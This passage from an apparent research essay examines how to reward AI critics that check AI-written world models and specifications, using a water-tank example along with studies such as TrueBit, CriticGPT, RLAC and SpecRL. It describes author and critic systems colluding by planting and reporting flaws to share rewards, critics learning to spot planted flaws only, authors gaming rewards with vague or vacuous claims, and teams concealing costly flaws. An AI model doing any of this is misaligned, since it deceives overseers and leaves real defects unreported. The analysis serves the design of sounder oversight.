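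A critic also loses nothing on average by raising false alarms. If it wrongly bets on 5 percent, it will usually lose most of its stake, even without a separate fine, but a rare lucky run makes up for those losses. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates and colleagues, 2022) shows that the contracts under which nobody can profit from a bad product are exactly e-values multiplied by a constant. According to *Truthful and Admissible Principal–Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters* (2026), the expected net payoff of someone who cares only about averages is C(E − 1), where C is the cost of taking part and E is the expected e-value. When the critic bets at fair odds against a correct model, E is 1 and the expected payoff is zero. Fair odds therefore remove the profit from false alarms but don't punish them. If the designer also supplies the stake, the critic can only gain.

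Paying in proportion to the logarithm of the capital solves both problems. The economist Robin Hanson arrived at the same payment by another route. In a market scoring rule, which Hanson (2003), in *Combinatorial Information Market Design*, proposes, there is always one current forecast, and anyone may replace it. Once the outcome is known, each person receives the score of their own forecast minus the score of the one they replaced. The score comes from a proper scoring rule, which favours honest forecasts just as the payment for stated confidence does. In the logarithmic version, a critic that replaces the author's P with Q earns

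b ln(Q(y)/P(y)),

where the designer chooses b. For the change from 1 to 5 percent, this is a gain of 1.61b on a day with high inflow and a loss of 0.041b on an ordinary day. The critic deposits enough to cover the largest possible loss. If the author's 1 percent was right after all, the critic loses about 2.5b over 100 days on average, so false alarms now do cost money.

A market scoring rule handles duplicates better than a price per report, because it pays critics only for improving on the current forecast. A critic that repeats the current 5 percent earns nothing. The designer's total payment depends only on the first and last forecasts, however many critics took part. If the author's forecast is right, even critics with perfect foresight cost the designer only 0.056b a day on average. The rule also pays a lone expert, whereas an ordinary betting market fails if only one trader knows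 anything about valves, because nobody will bet against that trader.

Betting pays critics very unequally for different flaws, though. With b at 100, correcting the inflow forecast earns a critic about 413 on average over 100 days. Correcting the chance of a blockage from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 earns about 1.4, even though a blockage floods the room within minutes. The designer would have to raise b for blockages to about 29,000 to make the two corrections equally profitable. In 99 out of 100 such 100-day periods, the critic would then lose about 265, and in the remaining one it would gain more than 67,000. Few small operators could afford that, and a critic in training would probably learn not to bet on blockages.

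### Hard limits and ranges of probability

A hard limit gives probability zero to everything beyond it. A critic can therefore buy a payoff on an inflow of 14 for nothing, and a single confirmed entry of 14 makes its capital infinite, which is why one counterexample is enough to refute the model. The tank's original model has a hard limit but no probabilities within it. It allows every distribution of inflow between 0 and 10, so a critic can win only if inflow leaves that range. Even a record in which inflow was always exactly 9.9 wouldn't count against the model.

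Many models fall between these extremes and give a range of probabilities. *The Smallest Probability Interval a Sequence Is Random for* (2021) describes the bets a critic may make against such a model, which must not gain on average under any probability in the range. Suppose the author gives high inflow a chance of 0.5 to 3 percent a day. A critic that thinks the chance is 5 percent has to bet at the odds for 3 percent, and a twentyfold gain takes about 520 days instead of 73. If the range extends to 5 percent, this critic can't expect to gain at all. An author could make its model unbeatable by allowing everything from 0 to 100 percent, but the verifier would then have to prove the specification for that whole range and would probably fail.

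Sets of probabilities with gaps are harder to test. Suppose a world model allows for two possible pumps, one with a 0.1 percent daily chance of high inflow and the other with a 5 percent chance, but the true chance is 1 percent. A daily bet that gains nothing on average with either pump also gains nothing at 1 percent, because its average gain there lies between its average gains with the two pumps. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for regulators who want to deter AI providers that break the rules and keep those that comply. A payment scheme can do both perfectly only if the set of non-compliant distributions is closed and convex, which means roughly that it includes its boundary and every mixture of its members. The same mathematics applies to a critic that should profit exactly when the world model is wrong.

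There is a way around this for the two pumps. Ramdas and colleagues let the bettor play a separate game against each distribution in the set and count only the lowest capital among the games. A critic that bets on 1 percent in both games would need about 213 days at the average rate to reach a capital of 20 in each. This works because the plant has the same pump every day in the author's model. If the model allowed the pump to change from day to day, it would be consistent with a long-run rate of 1 percent.

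### Flaws that no bet can settle

Betting finds only flaws that affect something the plant records. If nobody measures how hot the outlet pipe gets, no bet on its temperature can be settled. Critics also bet on the meter's readings rather than the inflow itself, so a critic that learned when the meter tends to read too high could win against a perfectly accurate model, unless the owner checked the readings against the tank's level, as for any other log entry. Greenland (2021) makes a related criticism of Shafer's approach in *There are natural scores*, saying that the approach needs real examples in which the assumptions behind the data are uncertain.

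Logs cover only what past controllers did. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proves that when an AI system that plans with a world model gets poor results, its records may not show whether the model is the cause. The paper constructs a family of worlds that produce identical records however long the system runs, although the model causes all of the loss in one world and none of it in another. This can happen even if the model perfectly predicts the results of everything the system does, because the worlds can differ only in the effects of untried actions. If the tank's owner has always opened the outlet at 80 litres, no record shows whether the pressure at 95 litres would jam the valve. To find out, the owner would have to fill the tank to 95 litres under supervision and let critics bet on what happens.

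Betting makes it just as hard for a critic to expose the blocked outlet if the model has no variable for a blockage, because the model then offers no odds on one. The model does assign zero probability to the level rising while the outlet is open and inflow is low, so a critic could bet on such a rise for free and win an unlimited amount. However, the bet would pay out only after the outlet had blocked. The written argument that earned a critic an experiment on a spare valve would come earlier and be more useful.

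Critics may also win bets on matters irrelevant to safety. Zhu and colleagues show that a tiny prediction error can change which action looks best, while a huge one can leave the value of every policy unchanged. If the tank's model also makes poor weather forecasts, critics will bet on the weather. The designer can prevent this by offering bets only on quantities the proof uses.

Bets about specifications mostly can't be settled this way, because no instrument can measure whether the owner minds 5 litres in the tank with the heater on. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) similarly concludes that scoring rules can value information in general when the truth becomes known, but that people have to judge its value otherwise. *Evidence Markets* (2026) proposes settling bets by the evidence that traders submit, with a language model as judge. For a specification,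 that would bring back the problem of judges overlooking the same cases as the author.

### Trials with simulators and language models

Nobody seems to have published a trial in which AI critics bet against an AI-written world model. The closest work on simulators uses them to set the bets. In *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, Chen and Weng (2026) aim to estimate a robot's average performance, such as its success rate, from a few expensive real trials. Before each trial, they use several simulators to set a bet against every possible average, giving more weight to simulators that predicted earlier trials well. An average is ruled out once the capital from betting against it reaches 20.

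Only real trials settle the bets, so the remaining range contains the true average with at least 95 percent probability, however bad the simulators are. In experiments, the range was about 52 percent narrower than with other methods, and about 32 percent narrower with at most 30 trials. A designer could reverse the roles by treating one simulator's forecasts as the odds and letting critics bet against them.

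In *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) had language models test scientific hypotheses in this way. One model designs experiments on existing data and another carries them out. Their system, POPPER, converts each result into an e-value, multiplies the e-values, and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 10. The bet is against the assumption that there is no effect, not against anyone's model.

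At that threshold the system should wrongly accept at most 10 percent of false hypotheses, and on three sets of tasks it accepted between 8 and 10 percent. When Huang and colleagues removed the step that checked each experiment's relevance, the error rate rose to 34 and 30 percent on the two biology sets. With a weaker language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, it reached 78 percent on one of them. The mathematical guarantee holds only if each experiment really tests the hypothesis and the model calculates the result correctly, so an adjudicator still has to check both.

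*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) also tested a market scoring rule with language models. Ten agents, in most runs copies of a small Llama model, traded on 50 questions under Hanson's logarithmic rule. Each agent started with $100 and kept its winnings, so accurate agents could place larger bets later. The ten were all right or all wrong far more often than independent forecasters would be, and they tended to fail together on the hard questions. Ten such critics could all leave a wrong forecast for the tank unchanged, even though any one of them would earn money by correcting it.

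## Planting known flaws to keep critics searching

As an author gets better at writing world models, critics get less reward for checking them and eventually stop. The owner then receives no reports and can't tell whether the critics stopped looking or searched everywhere and found nothing. To keep critics searching, the designer can plant flaws in places only the designer knows and reward critics for finding those too.

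### Why critics stop

At a payment of 50, searching the tank's log is worthwhile only if the chance of a false bound is above 4 percent. If a better author lowers that chance from 20 percent to 2 percent, a search still costs 1 but earns only 0.5 on average, so operators stop paying for it. A manufacturer with a thousand tanks, each with its own model, would then have about 20 false bounds that nobody reports.

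A payment above 100 would get the critics searching again. But if the author improves tenfold again, the payment has to exceed 1,000, which is all the flaw is worth to the owner. For the valve fault, the payment already has to exceed 5,000 when the chance is 2 percent.

Blockchain researchers call this problem the verifier's dilemma. A blockchain is a public ledger that many computers, called miners, maintain by competing to add the next block of entries. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues showed in *Demystifying incentives in the consensus computer* (2015) that miners have good reason to accept other people's entries unchecked when checking them takes significant computing effort. Teutsch and Reitwießner explain in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2017) that miners that check fall behind in the race to add the next block, while those that don't risk building on an invalid one.

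Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) state this dilemma as a theorem in *It Takes Two*. In their model, someone submits results, and a verifier reports "success" or "fail" for each one, with the option of checking it first at a cost. Honest results always pass the check. Under these conditions, no payment rule has a stable outcome in which every result is honest and the verifier always checks. If every result were honest, the verifier could report "success" without checking, receive the same payment and save the cost. Fines for missed errors can make errors rarer but can't eliminate them, because checking is worthwhile only while some errors remain.

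### Forced errors in TrueBit

Teutsch and Reitwießner designed TrueBit, a market in which a solver performs a computation for a fee and anyone may check the answer. If TrueBit paid people for checking, they could take the money without doing the work, but if it paid only for errors, they would have no reason to check answers they expected to be correct. TrueBit therefore pays for errors and deliberately plants some so that people keep checking.

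The solver prepares a right and a wrong answer and publishes a hash of each. (A hash is a short fingerprint of a text, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same one.) A random draw, which depends partly on a secret number the solver fixed beforehand, then determines which answer the solver submits. On average, the draw selects the wrong answer for one task in a thousand. Verifiers must decide whether to object before the solver reveals the secret number. Those who object to a forced error win a jackpot, and the customer still gets the right answer.

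If a check costs 1, the jackpot must exceed 1,000. Customers fund it through a tax, which Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate at 500 to 5,000 percent of the cost of the task, partly because verifiers may want extra pay when rewards are so rare. The jackpot shrinks so steeply with each additional objection that nobody gains by objecting under two names, as finders sometimes can in audit contests. But an attacker willing to forgo the money could object a hundred times and leave almost nothing for honest verifiers. If those verifiers quit, the attacker could submit a wrong answer unchecked.

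After the design appeared, readers found two weaknesses that matter for world models too. Zack Lawrence noticed that a solver could publish the secret number early. Verifiers would see that no error had been forced and stop checking, so the solver could submit a wrong answer unchallenged. TrueBit now fines solvers who do this and rewards whoever reports them. Sina Habibian and Harley Swick pointed out that after a forced error, nobody had a reason to check the supposedly right answer that replaced it. In the revised design, verifiers choose which of the two answers to challenge before they know which one the solver put forward.

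*A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit* (2018) proposes dropping forced errors and giving each task to several solvers, with any disagreement between them starting a dispute. The tank's owner could likewise compare models written by several authors. But if the authors are copies of one AI system, they may all leave out the blocked outlet.

### Why one planted flaw is enough in theory

*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) adds planted flaws to the earlier *Crowdsearch* model, in which each critic searches only if its private cost is below a cut-off. The designer divides a fixed prize budget between real and planted flaws, and chooses how easy the planted flaws are to find.

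In this model, the designer needs only one planted flaw. Planted flaws help the designer only by attracting critics, and putting all the prize money on the flaw that is easiest to find attracts at least as many critics as spreading it over several.

The example has two critics, each with a search cost between 0 and 1. A real flaw exists with probability 0.5, a search finds an existing flaw half the time, and finding it is worth 2 to the designer. The prize budget is 0.5. If all of it goes to the real flaw, a search earns a critic at most 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 on average, and slightly less after accounting for the rival. Each critic therefore searches only if its cost is below about 0.121, and the designer's average payoff after prizes is 0.088.

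Now suppose the designer plants a flaw that every search finds and offers a prize of one quarter for it. The cut-off rises to 0.222, and the chance that the critics find an existing real flaw rises from 12 to 21 percent. Average payments more than triple, but the designer's payoff still rises to 0.111. (The prizes printed in the paper, 4/14 for the real flaw and 3/14 for the planted one, give 0.109 by its own formulas.)

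Critics rarely win a prize for a real flaw, so the prize has to be large to attract them, and the designer's budget may not cover it. A much smaller prize for a planted flaw attracts just as many critics. In this model, the designer pays the same on average either way, because average payments depend only on how many critics search.

Planting therefore helps when the designer wants more searching than the budget can induce with prizes for real flaws alone. In the example, this is the case for any budget below 16/17, or about 0.94. Gersbach and colleagues add that planting is particularly useful when real flaws are likely, but in their example it also helps when the author rarely makes mistakes. If the chance of a real flaw falls from one half to 0.02, the same formulas put the limit at 0.998, so planting helps at slightly more budgets, although there is less to gain.

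The result assumes that a single search can turn up both the planted flaw and a real one, which isn't true for the tank. If the owner plants a contradiction, a critic can find it with a solver in seconds and collect the prize without considering the valves. Finding a planted flaw has to take the same work as finding the real flaws the owner is worried about, so the owner can't plant a very easy flaw, even though that is the best choice under the theory.

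### Proving that a flaw was planted

An outside operator has reason to distrust a designer who plants flaws. The designer could announce planted flaws and insert none, or could pay a smaller prize for a real flaw by claiming it was planted. Gersbach and colleagues suggest publishing a commitment before the search begins.

For the tank, the designer could write down the planted change, add a long random string, and publish the hash of the two together. Without the string, critics could hash every likely change until one matched, because the tank's texts are so short. When the search is over, the designer publishes the note and the string, and anyone can recompute the hash. Each text should come with exactly one hash, even if it has no planted flaw, so that the hashes don't show which texts to search.

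Until the designer opens a cryptographic commitment, it doesn't prove that the program contains a planted flaw. A zero-knowledge proof can show this from the start without revealing where the flaw is, but it requires much more complex software. A critic in training needs neither, because it can't refuse to search.

### Contests with altered programs

Certora, a company that makes verification software for blockchain programs, has used planted flaws in contests for people who write specifications. Contestants earn money when their specifications reject faulty programs. Code4rena's *Blockswap Formal Verification Contest with Certora* (2023) offered $30,000, with 55 percent for catching real bugs and 35 percent for catching bugs that Certora had inserted and kept secret until the deadline. The remaining 10 percent was split equally among everyone whose specification accepted the original program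 and rejected some inserted bugs that Certora had published at the start. The finders of each real or secret bug shared its prize under the 0.9 formula that HackenProof also uses.

If nobody found a real bug, 78 percent of the money was paid for finding the secret bugs and 22 percent for participation. This gave people a reason to work hard on a program that might have no real bugs, without using the leftover money to reward reports on minor issues. Later contests seem to have relied on secret bugs even more. The *Practical Guide to Certora Formal Verification Contests* gives the split as 70 percent for secret bugs, 20 percent for real bugs and 10 percent for participation.

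The tank's owner could test the specification in the same way, by altering the controller. Certora's *Assessing your specs through mutation testing* explains that if an altered program still passes, the specification probably has a gap. The controller that never closes the outlet passes, which exposes the missing lower limit. A controller that opens the outlet at 75 litres instead of 80 also passes but is acceptable, so somebody still has to judge which alterations matter.

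Certora has also paid people to invent the alterations. Its *Reward Challenge* offered 200 USDC (about $200) for an altered program that a published specification failed to catch. Entrants also had to supply a new rule that rejected the altered program and accepted the original. This is very close to rewarding a critic for finding a flaw in a specification, and the verifier can check most of the evidence.

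DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge planted flaws for AI systems to find. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the scored part of the final contained 63 known vulnerabilities. Most resembled historical ones but were handmade, so that language models couldn't simply rely on memorized answers. Eight tasks had no planted flaw. Previously unknown real flaws also earned points (*PatchIsland*, 2026), so systems had some reason to keep looking in those tasks.

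### Critics trained on inserted bugs

OpenAI used planted flaws to train CriticGPT, an early AI code critic based on GPT-4 (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and these rankings supplied the reward for training.

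Contractors could judge critiques more easily when they knew where the bug was, and they agreed with each other more often. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, even on naturally occurring bugs, although only an automated evaluation measured this. CriticGPT caught more inserted bugs than contractors who spent a median of 50 minutes on each review. On naturally occurring bugs, raters preferred its critiques to human ones in 63 percent of comparisons.

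Critics that invented more problems also tended to catch more real bugs, since a longer list is more likely to include any particular bug. McAleese and colleagues could trade one against the other by favouring longer or shorter critiques, but didn't know which balance was best for training other models. Contractors working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer invented ones.

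The training also taught CriticGPT to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, which is a risk for any scheme with planted flaws. On naturally occurring bugs, one version was less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT, which had received more training. Even on those bugs, though, it did better than a ChatGPT model trained for a similar length of time.

### Planting flaws in the tank's texts

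A designer can plant a flaw in a specification by deleting a constraint, for example by cutting "stays between 20 and 100" down to "never exceeds 100", or by widening a bound, say from 100 litres to 110. Both changes make the specification too permissive. In a world model, the designer would usually narrow a range instead, because wrongly excluding real conditions is the more dangerous error there. The designer can also drop a variable, such as the minute that passes between two readings of the level.

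Under the tank's written rule, a false number counts only if correcting it makes the proof fail. If the designer plants a flaw by lowering the inflow bound from 10 to 5, a critic who finds it would get no reward with the original controller, which is safe under either bound. The designer has to supply a controller whose safety depends on the false bound, such as one that opens the outlet only at 95 litres. With inflow of at most 5, a level just under 95 stays below 100 until the next reading, so the verifier accepts this controller. With the true bound of 10, the tank can overflow before the next reading, so the proof fails.

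The designer can use the search condition to work out how often to plant flaws. If a model has a 2 percent chance of containing an unplanted false bound and the reward for finding one is 50, planting equally hard-to-find false bounds in just over one model in fifty makes the log search worthwhile again. If the reward is 600 and planted missing effects are as hard to find as the valve fault, the designer needs to plant one in about one model in six. Planting at that rate also helps a critic in training, which would earn its first reward for a missing effect after about 110 searches on average instead of 1,000.

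The number of planted flaws should vary from text to text. If every text has exactly one, critics will learn to stop as soon as they find it. The designer can draw the number from a Poisson distribution. If a search finds each flaw independently and with the same probability, the number still hidden doesn't depend on how many the critic has found, so finding one gives the critic no reason to stop.

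### When critics learn what planted flaws look like

The main objection to planting is that critics may learn to recognize planted flaws and look for nothing else. If a critic can easily tell which tank models the designer has altered, it will search only those. The models the owner uses then go unchecked, like the wrong answers in Lawrence's attack on TrueBit.

A critic may be able to tell which texts contain a planted flaw without reading them closely. In some AI Cyber Challenge tasks, systems had to examine a recent change to a program. According to Zhang and colleagues, changes with a known vulnerability ranged from 163 to 1,407 lines, while those without one ranged from about 3,200 to over a million. A system trained on many such tasks could have learned to skip the long changes. The tank's designer could remove this clue by making harmless edits of the same size to texts without a planted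 flaw.

McAleese and colleagues tested for such clues by training other models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, which suggests there was no trivial clue, but larger ones did better. In the 10 percent of cases where the largest model was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54 percent of the time, so they probably weren't relying on the same clues. Today's critics are far more capable than those of 2024, so a designer should repeat the test with a model at least as strong as the critic.

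Disguising planted flaws doesn't help critics find flaws nobody thought to plant. An owner who has thought of a blocked outlet will add it to the model, so planted flaws come from what the owner already knows. If the owner hasn't thought of a blocked outlet, a critic could get very good at finding planted flaws and still never ask what happens when the outlet blocks.

The best reply is that critics may learn a general habit. A critic that has found a missing sensor delay, a missing pump failure and a missing leak may start to compare the model's variables with the plant's parts, which would eventually lead it to the valve. There is some evidence of such transfer from CriticGPT. It was trained on code but also reviewed other kinds of answers that a human had rated flawless. Contractors checked some of the problems it reported and agreed in 24 percent of those cases that the problem substantially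 lowered the answer's rating. When a second person rated such answers again without a critique, the figure was 6 percent.

A designer can test for this habit by leaving out one kind of flaw during training, such as missing leaks, and planting it only afterwards. If the critic finds the missing leaks as readily as the flaws it trained on, it has probably learned to find more than the kinds of flaw in its training. But the designer still thought of the missing leaks, and they may resemble the training flaws more than a real oversight would. The share of planted flaws that critics find can also help estimate how many real flaws remain, but this too is less reliable when real flaws differ from planted ones. Critics also need a separate incentive to look for unfamiliar flaws, such as a larger reward for any confirmed flaw of a kind the designer has never planted.

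### Removing every planted flaw before use

A planted flaw that stays in the text is as dangerous as a real one. The controller that opens the outlet at 95 litres has a valid proof under the false inflow bound, and somebody could install it. It is safest if the designer puts flaws only in copies of the original and keeps those copies and their controllers away from the plant. Before use, a program can compare the hash of the installed text with that of the original, and the verifier can repeat the proof.

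Whenever a critic reports a real flaw in one of the copies, the owner corrects the original. Each correction can introduce a new flaw, but critics have little reason to check the corrected text if they know it is the final version and has no planted flaws. Habibian and Swick found this gap in TrueBit. The designer should therefore send the corrected text out again among fresh copies with planted flaws, without telling the critics which one the owner will use.

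## Choosing opposed or shared rewards for author and critic

An author can also plant flaws. If it tells a critic where they are, the critic can earn the reward without searching and split it with the author. Whether they gain from this depends on the author's penalty for each confirmed flaw. The designer can give the author and critic opposed rewards, shared rewards, or something in between. This choice affects which flaws the critic reports and how much the author claims.

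### Three rules for the tank

Under a zero-sum reward, the author loses exactly what the critic gains. For example, if the reward for a confirmed flaw is 50, the critic gains 50 and the author loses 50.

A shared reward gives the author and critic the same score, based on the quality of the final text. Suppose each receives 40 if the verifier can prove the controller safe under the final text and no confirmed flaw remains in it, and 0 otherwise.

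Under a mixed rule, the critic earns 50 for each confirmed flaw. The author earns 40 for a usable final text and loses 20 for each confirmed flaw.

The table shows the author's income followed by the critic's, before either pays for computation.

| Outcome | Zero-sum | Shared | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The critic finds nothing and the text is usable | 0 / 0 | 40 / 40 | 40 / 0 |
| The critic finds a flaw and the author repairs it | −50 / 50 | 40 / 40 | 20 / 50 |
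| The critic finds a flaw that no edit can repair | −50 / 50 | 0 / 0 | −20 / 50 |
| The author writes something too vague to be wrong or useful | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Two of the tank's four flaws are easy to repair. The author can delete the contradictory line about the pump and add a lower limit of 20 litres, which the original controller already meets. The other two need more than an edit. If the model allows the outlet to block, the proof fails until the owner fits a second outlet. If the author raises the inflow bound to 14, the model becomes true, but no controller can stop the tank overflowing, because the outlet drains only 12 litres a minute.

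### When the author hides a flaw for the critic

Under the mixed rule, a pair with a flawless text earns 40 in total. Suppose the author adds a contradictory line, the critic reports it, and the author deletes it. The author now earns 20 and the critic 50, so the pair gains 30 without the owner learning anything.

Let d be the author's penalty for a confirmed flaw and v the critic's reward for reporting it. If the author plants a flaw for the critic to report, their combined gain is v − d, so they benefit whenever d is less than v. The smallest penalty that removes this gain is d = v, which is the zero-sum rule. The author can still receive a separate reward for usefulness, because the planted flaw doesn't change that reward.

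If the designer rewards every critic that reports the flaw, the author's penalty has to match the critics' total reward. An author with four friendly critics would earn them a total of 200 per planted flaw, so a penalty of 50 would leave the group with a gain of 150.

Assigning critics at random lowers the penalty needed to deter an author from planting a flaw only if honest critics can find it. Suppose ten operators run critics and one of them is the author's accomplice. If an honest critic would find the planted flaw half the time, the pair gains 0.1 × 50 on average and the author incurs the penalty with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so a penalty of just over 9 is enough. But the author chooses where to hide the flaw. If no honest critic would ever find it, the penalty has to be 50 again. With a smaller penalty, random assignment could make the tank more dangerous, because the flaw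 would stay in the text nine times out of ten.

A full penalty also hurts honest authors, because they make mistakes too. Suppose a critic earns 50 for finding a false bound and 600 for finding a missing valve fault. With one search for each flaw, the author loses 5 + 6 = 11 on average, using the chances from the earlier calculations. If ten critics independently search for the valve fault and only the first finder is rewarded, the average loss rises to about 53. The author earns only 40 for a usable text, so it would do better to refuse the job. A designer who adds critics therefore has to raise the author's reward for useful work.

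When a critic is penalized for a false alarm, the author should not receive the reward the critic loses. A strictly zero-sum rule would give that reward to the author, so the author could gain by writing true lines that look false. For example, in a list of flows in litres per minute, it might write that the outlet drains 720 litres per hour. That equals 12 litres per minute, but a careless critic might miss the change of unit and report the figure as far too high.

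These calculations assume that somebody cares about the pair's total reward, such as a company that operates both systems. Training normally adjusts the author according to its own score, so a bonus for the critic doesn't reinforce the author for planting flaws. The danger is probably greater with systems that have finished training and know the reward rules, especially if they are copies of one model and can guess where the other would hide a flaw.

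### Claims that nobody can refute

Under a purely zero-sum rule, the author can never earn more than zero. If it writes that inflow is at most 10, it loses 5 on average from a log search. It loses nothing by writing that inflow is between zero and infinity, because no log entry can refute that. The rule therefore favours the second claim, which is useless because no controller can protect the tank from unlimited inflow.

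The designer therefore has to reward usefulness as well. Suppose the author receives a reward of 40 if the verifier can prove the controller safe, and loses 50 for a confirmed flaw. Suppose also that the chance of an inflow above 10 is 0.2, and the chance of one above 12 is 0.05.

| Claimed upper bound on inflow | Payment for usefulness | Average penalty | Author's average income |
|---|---|---|---|
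| 10 litres a minute | 40 | 5 | 35 |
| 12 litres a minute | 40 | 1.25 | 38.75 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The author does best with a bound of 12. The original controller still works under this bound, since the level never reaches 92 litres. This is a good result because the author leaves as much margin as the proof allows. Rewarding usefulness without a penalty would have the opposite effect, because the proof also succeeds with a bound of 1 or with a contradiction.

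### What happened with an opposed critic

*RLAC* uses an almost purely zero-sum training method. If the validator confirms the failure the critic named, the critic scores 1 and the author 0. Otherwise, the author scores 1 and the critic 0.

In one experiment, a model with 4 billion parameters wrote eight-sentence biographies, and a program compared disputed facts with Wikipedia. Before training, the model stated about 20 correct facts and 12 wrong ones per biography. After training against a fixed critic, it stated about 18 correct and 4 wrong. When the critic trained along with it, the model stated 22 correct and 5 wrong.

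The author trained with the fixed critic got a slightly higher share of its facts right, 82.5 percent against 81.7, but it stated fewer correct facts than before training. It seems to have shifted slightly toward safer claims. The requirement to write eight sentences may have limited this shift, since an author free to write one sentence could have avoided almost every error.

A critic that learns is harder for the author to evade. The fixed critic soon became less effective against the author, and about 81 percent of the facts it disputed were correct. After 16 rounds, about 60 percent of the facts the trained critic disputed were correct, so most of its objections were also false alarms, but it kept finding real errors. The trained critic was weak enough in the first rounds to do harm. With a larger author of 8 billion parameters, the share of correct facts fell from 65.3 to 64.1 percent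 before rising to 88.9 percent.

In the second experiment, which used code, the critic proposed a test that the author's program should fail. Over three rounds, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39 percent. According to the researchers, the fixed critic began to repeat small variations of its earlier tests, and the author avoided them by simplifying its programs without fixing the bugs.

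The author trained against the learning critic solved 93.3 percent of the benchmark's problems on the first attempt, compared with 92.1 percent for the author trained against the fixed critic and 91.5 percent before training. The scores match those for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, where the two trained authors differ by two problems. The falling detection rate is better evidence that the fixed critic had stopped working.

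An opposed critic greatly reduced the amount of checking. The method used about 192,000 test executions, while a rival method that ran all the available tests used 7.86 million and had a slightly lower average score across the coding benchmarks. But this reduction depends on a trustworthy validator. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts on the biographies with random ones, the author ended up slightly worse than before training.

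### Measuring whether a specification is useful

If a world model allows every outcome, the proof fails and reveals the flaw. But a specification that rules nothing out always passes, so rewarding its author for successful proofs would encourage the vagueness the reward was meant to prevent. The designer needs a measure that rises as the specification rules out more bad outcomes.

*SpecRL* has such a measure for specifications of existing programs. A language model proposes inputs, the program runs on them, and the language model changes the results into plausible wrong ones. An author in training receives up to 1 point for each specification: 0.05 if the answer contains readable code, a further 0.15 if the code compiles, a further 0.30 if the verifier accepts it, and up to 0.50 in proportion to the share of wrong outputs that the specification rejects.

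Vacuous specifications get zero reward. Without this rule, a vacuous specification that passed the verifier would get 0.50, while a serious attempt that compiled but failed verification would get 0.20. The author might then learn to write vacuous specifications and take a long time to unlearn it.

One example program reports whether a list contains a named item. Of its eight wrong outputs, two claim that an absent item is present and six claim that a present item is absent. The specification supplied with the program rejects only the first two. When the reward was based on a comparison with this reference specification, the author got full marks once its own specification was provably stronger, and it stopped improving after rejecting five of the eight. Under the graded reward, the author kept improving until its specification rejected all eight.

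The researchers tested the largest author, which has 7 billion parameters, on 232 programs before and after this training, allowing eight attempts at each program. The number of programs with a specification that passed the verifier rose from 26 to 39, and the average share of wrong outputs rejected rose from 21.35 to 27 percent.

Both parts of the reward seem necessary. In a smaller model, removing the reward for rejecting wrong outputs reduced the share of them rejected on a single attempt from 22.24 to 19.11 percent. Removing the reward for passing the verifier raised that share to 29.42 percent, but the author then produced fewer provable specifications than before this training. It had learned to reject wrong outputs by making claims that the program didn't satisfy.

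For the tank, the owner could collect records of bad days, such as one with 5 litres in the tank and the heater on, and reward the author for each bad day its specification rejects. The list would also need some good days, including cleaning day, because otherwise a specification that rejected everything would score best. The wrong outputs in *SpecRL* are fixed in advance, so an author can only learn to exclude what is already on the list. A live critic could keep adding to the list, which would combine this measure of usefulness with the changing opposition that worked in *RLAC*.

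### Flaws that a team keeps to itself

With a shared reward, the author gains nothing by planting a flaw and then repairing it, because the final text is unchanged. A shared reward also gives the author a reason to tell the critic about its doubts, such as whether the outlet always drains 12 litres a minute, because the critic might know the answer. An author with a zero-sum reward would rather not draw attention to them.

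But the reward depends on which flaws the pair can repair. Let r be the chance that somebody else finds an unreported flaw before the designer pays. If the critic reports the contradictory assumption, the author deletes it and each earns 40. If the critic stays silent, each earns 40(1 − r) on average, so reporting is worth 40r to the critic, or 4 if r is 0.1. If nobody else checks, the critic gains nothing from reporting even this flaw and has no reason to spend effort searching.

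If the critic reports the blocked outlet, the proof fails and both earn nothing. If the critic stays silent, each earns 40(1 − r), or 36 at the same r. The critic therefore does better by staying silent unless somebody else is certain to find the flaw. The same is true of the logged inflow of 14. A shared reward leads the pair to polish the text and leave unreported the two flaws that would require the owner to buy new equipment.

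One remedy is to reward honest warnings. The designer could give the author and the critic 25 each for a text that lists the blocked outlet as an open problem. Reporting the problem is then better for them if 25 exceeds 40(1 − r), that is, if r is above 37.5 percent. If outside checks are rarer than that, the designer has to reward a text with an open problem nearly as much as a complete one, which leaves the author little reason to solve the problems it can.

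### Criticism that spoils a correct text

An author and critic that share a reward may also act on comments that no adjudicator has confirmed. For example, the author may replace a correct limit on inflow of 10 litres a minute with a false limit of 8 because the critic insists on it. An author should improve its text when criticism is right and leave it alone when criticism is wrong, but a reward based only on the final version doesn't distinguish these two skills well.

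In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for how its answer changed after criticism. The model answered a multiple-choice question in chemistry, biology or earth science. It then received a standard comment that challenged the answer, asked for verification or expressed approval, but never revealed the solution. The model then answered again and received one of four rewards.

| First answer | Second answer | Reward |
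|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | +1.0 |
| Right | Right | +0.6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −0.1 |
| Right | Wrong | −1.0 |

Average accuracy after criticism rose from 38.15 to 51.49 percent for a model with 4 billion parameters and from 45.40 to 55.59 percent for one with 9 billion. Rewarding only the second answer had almost no net effect in the larger model, because it made the model correct more wrong answers but also change more right answers to wrong ones.

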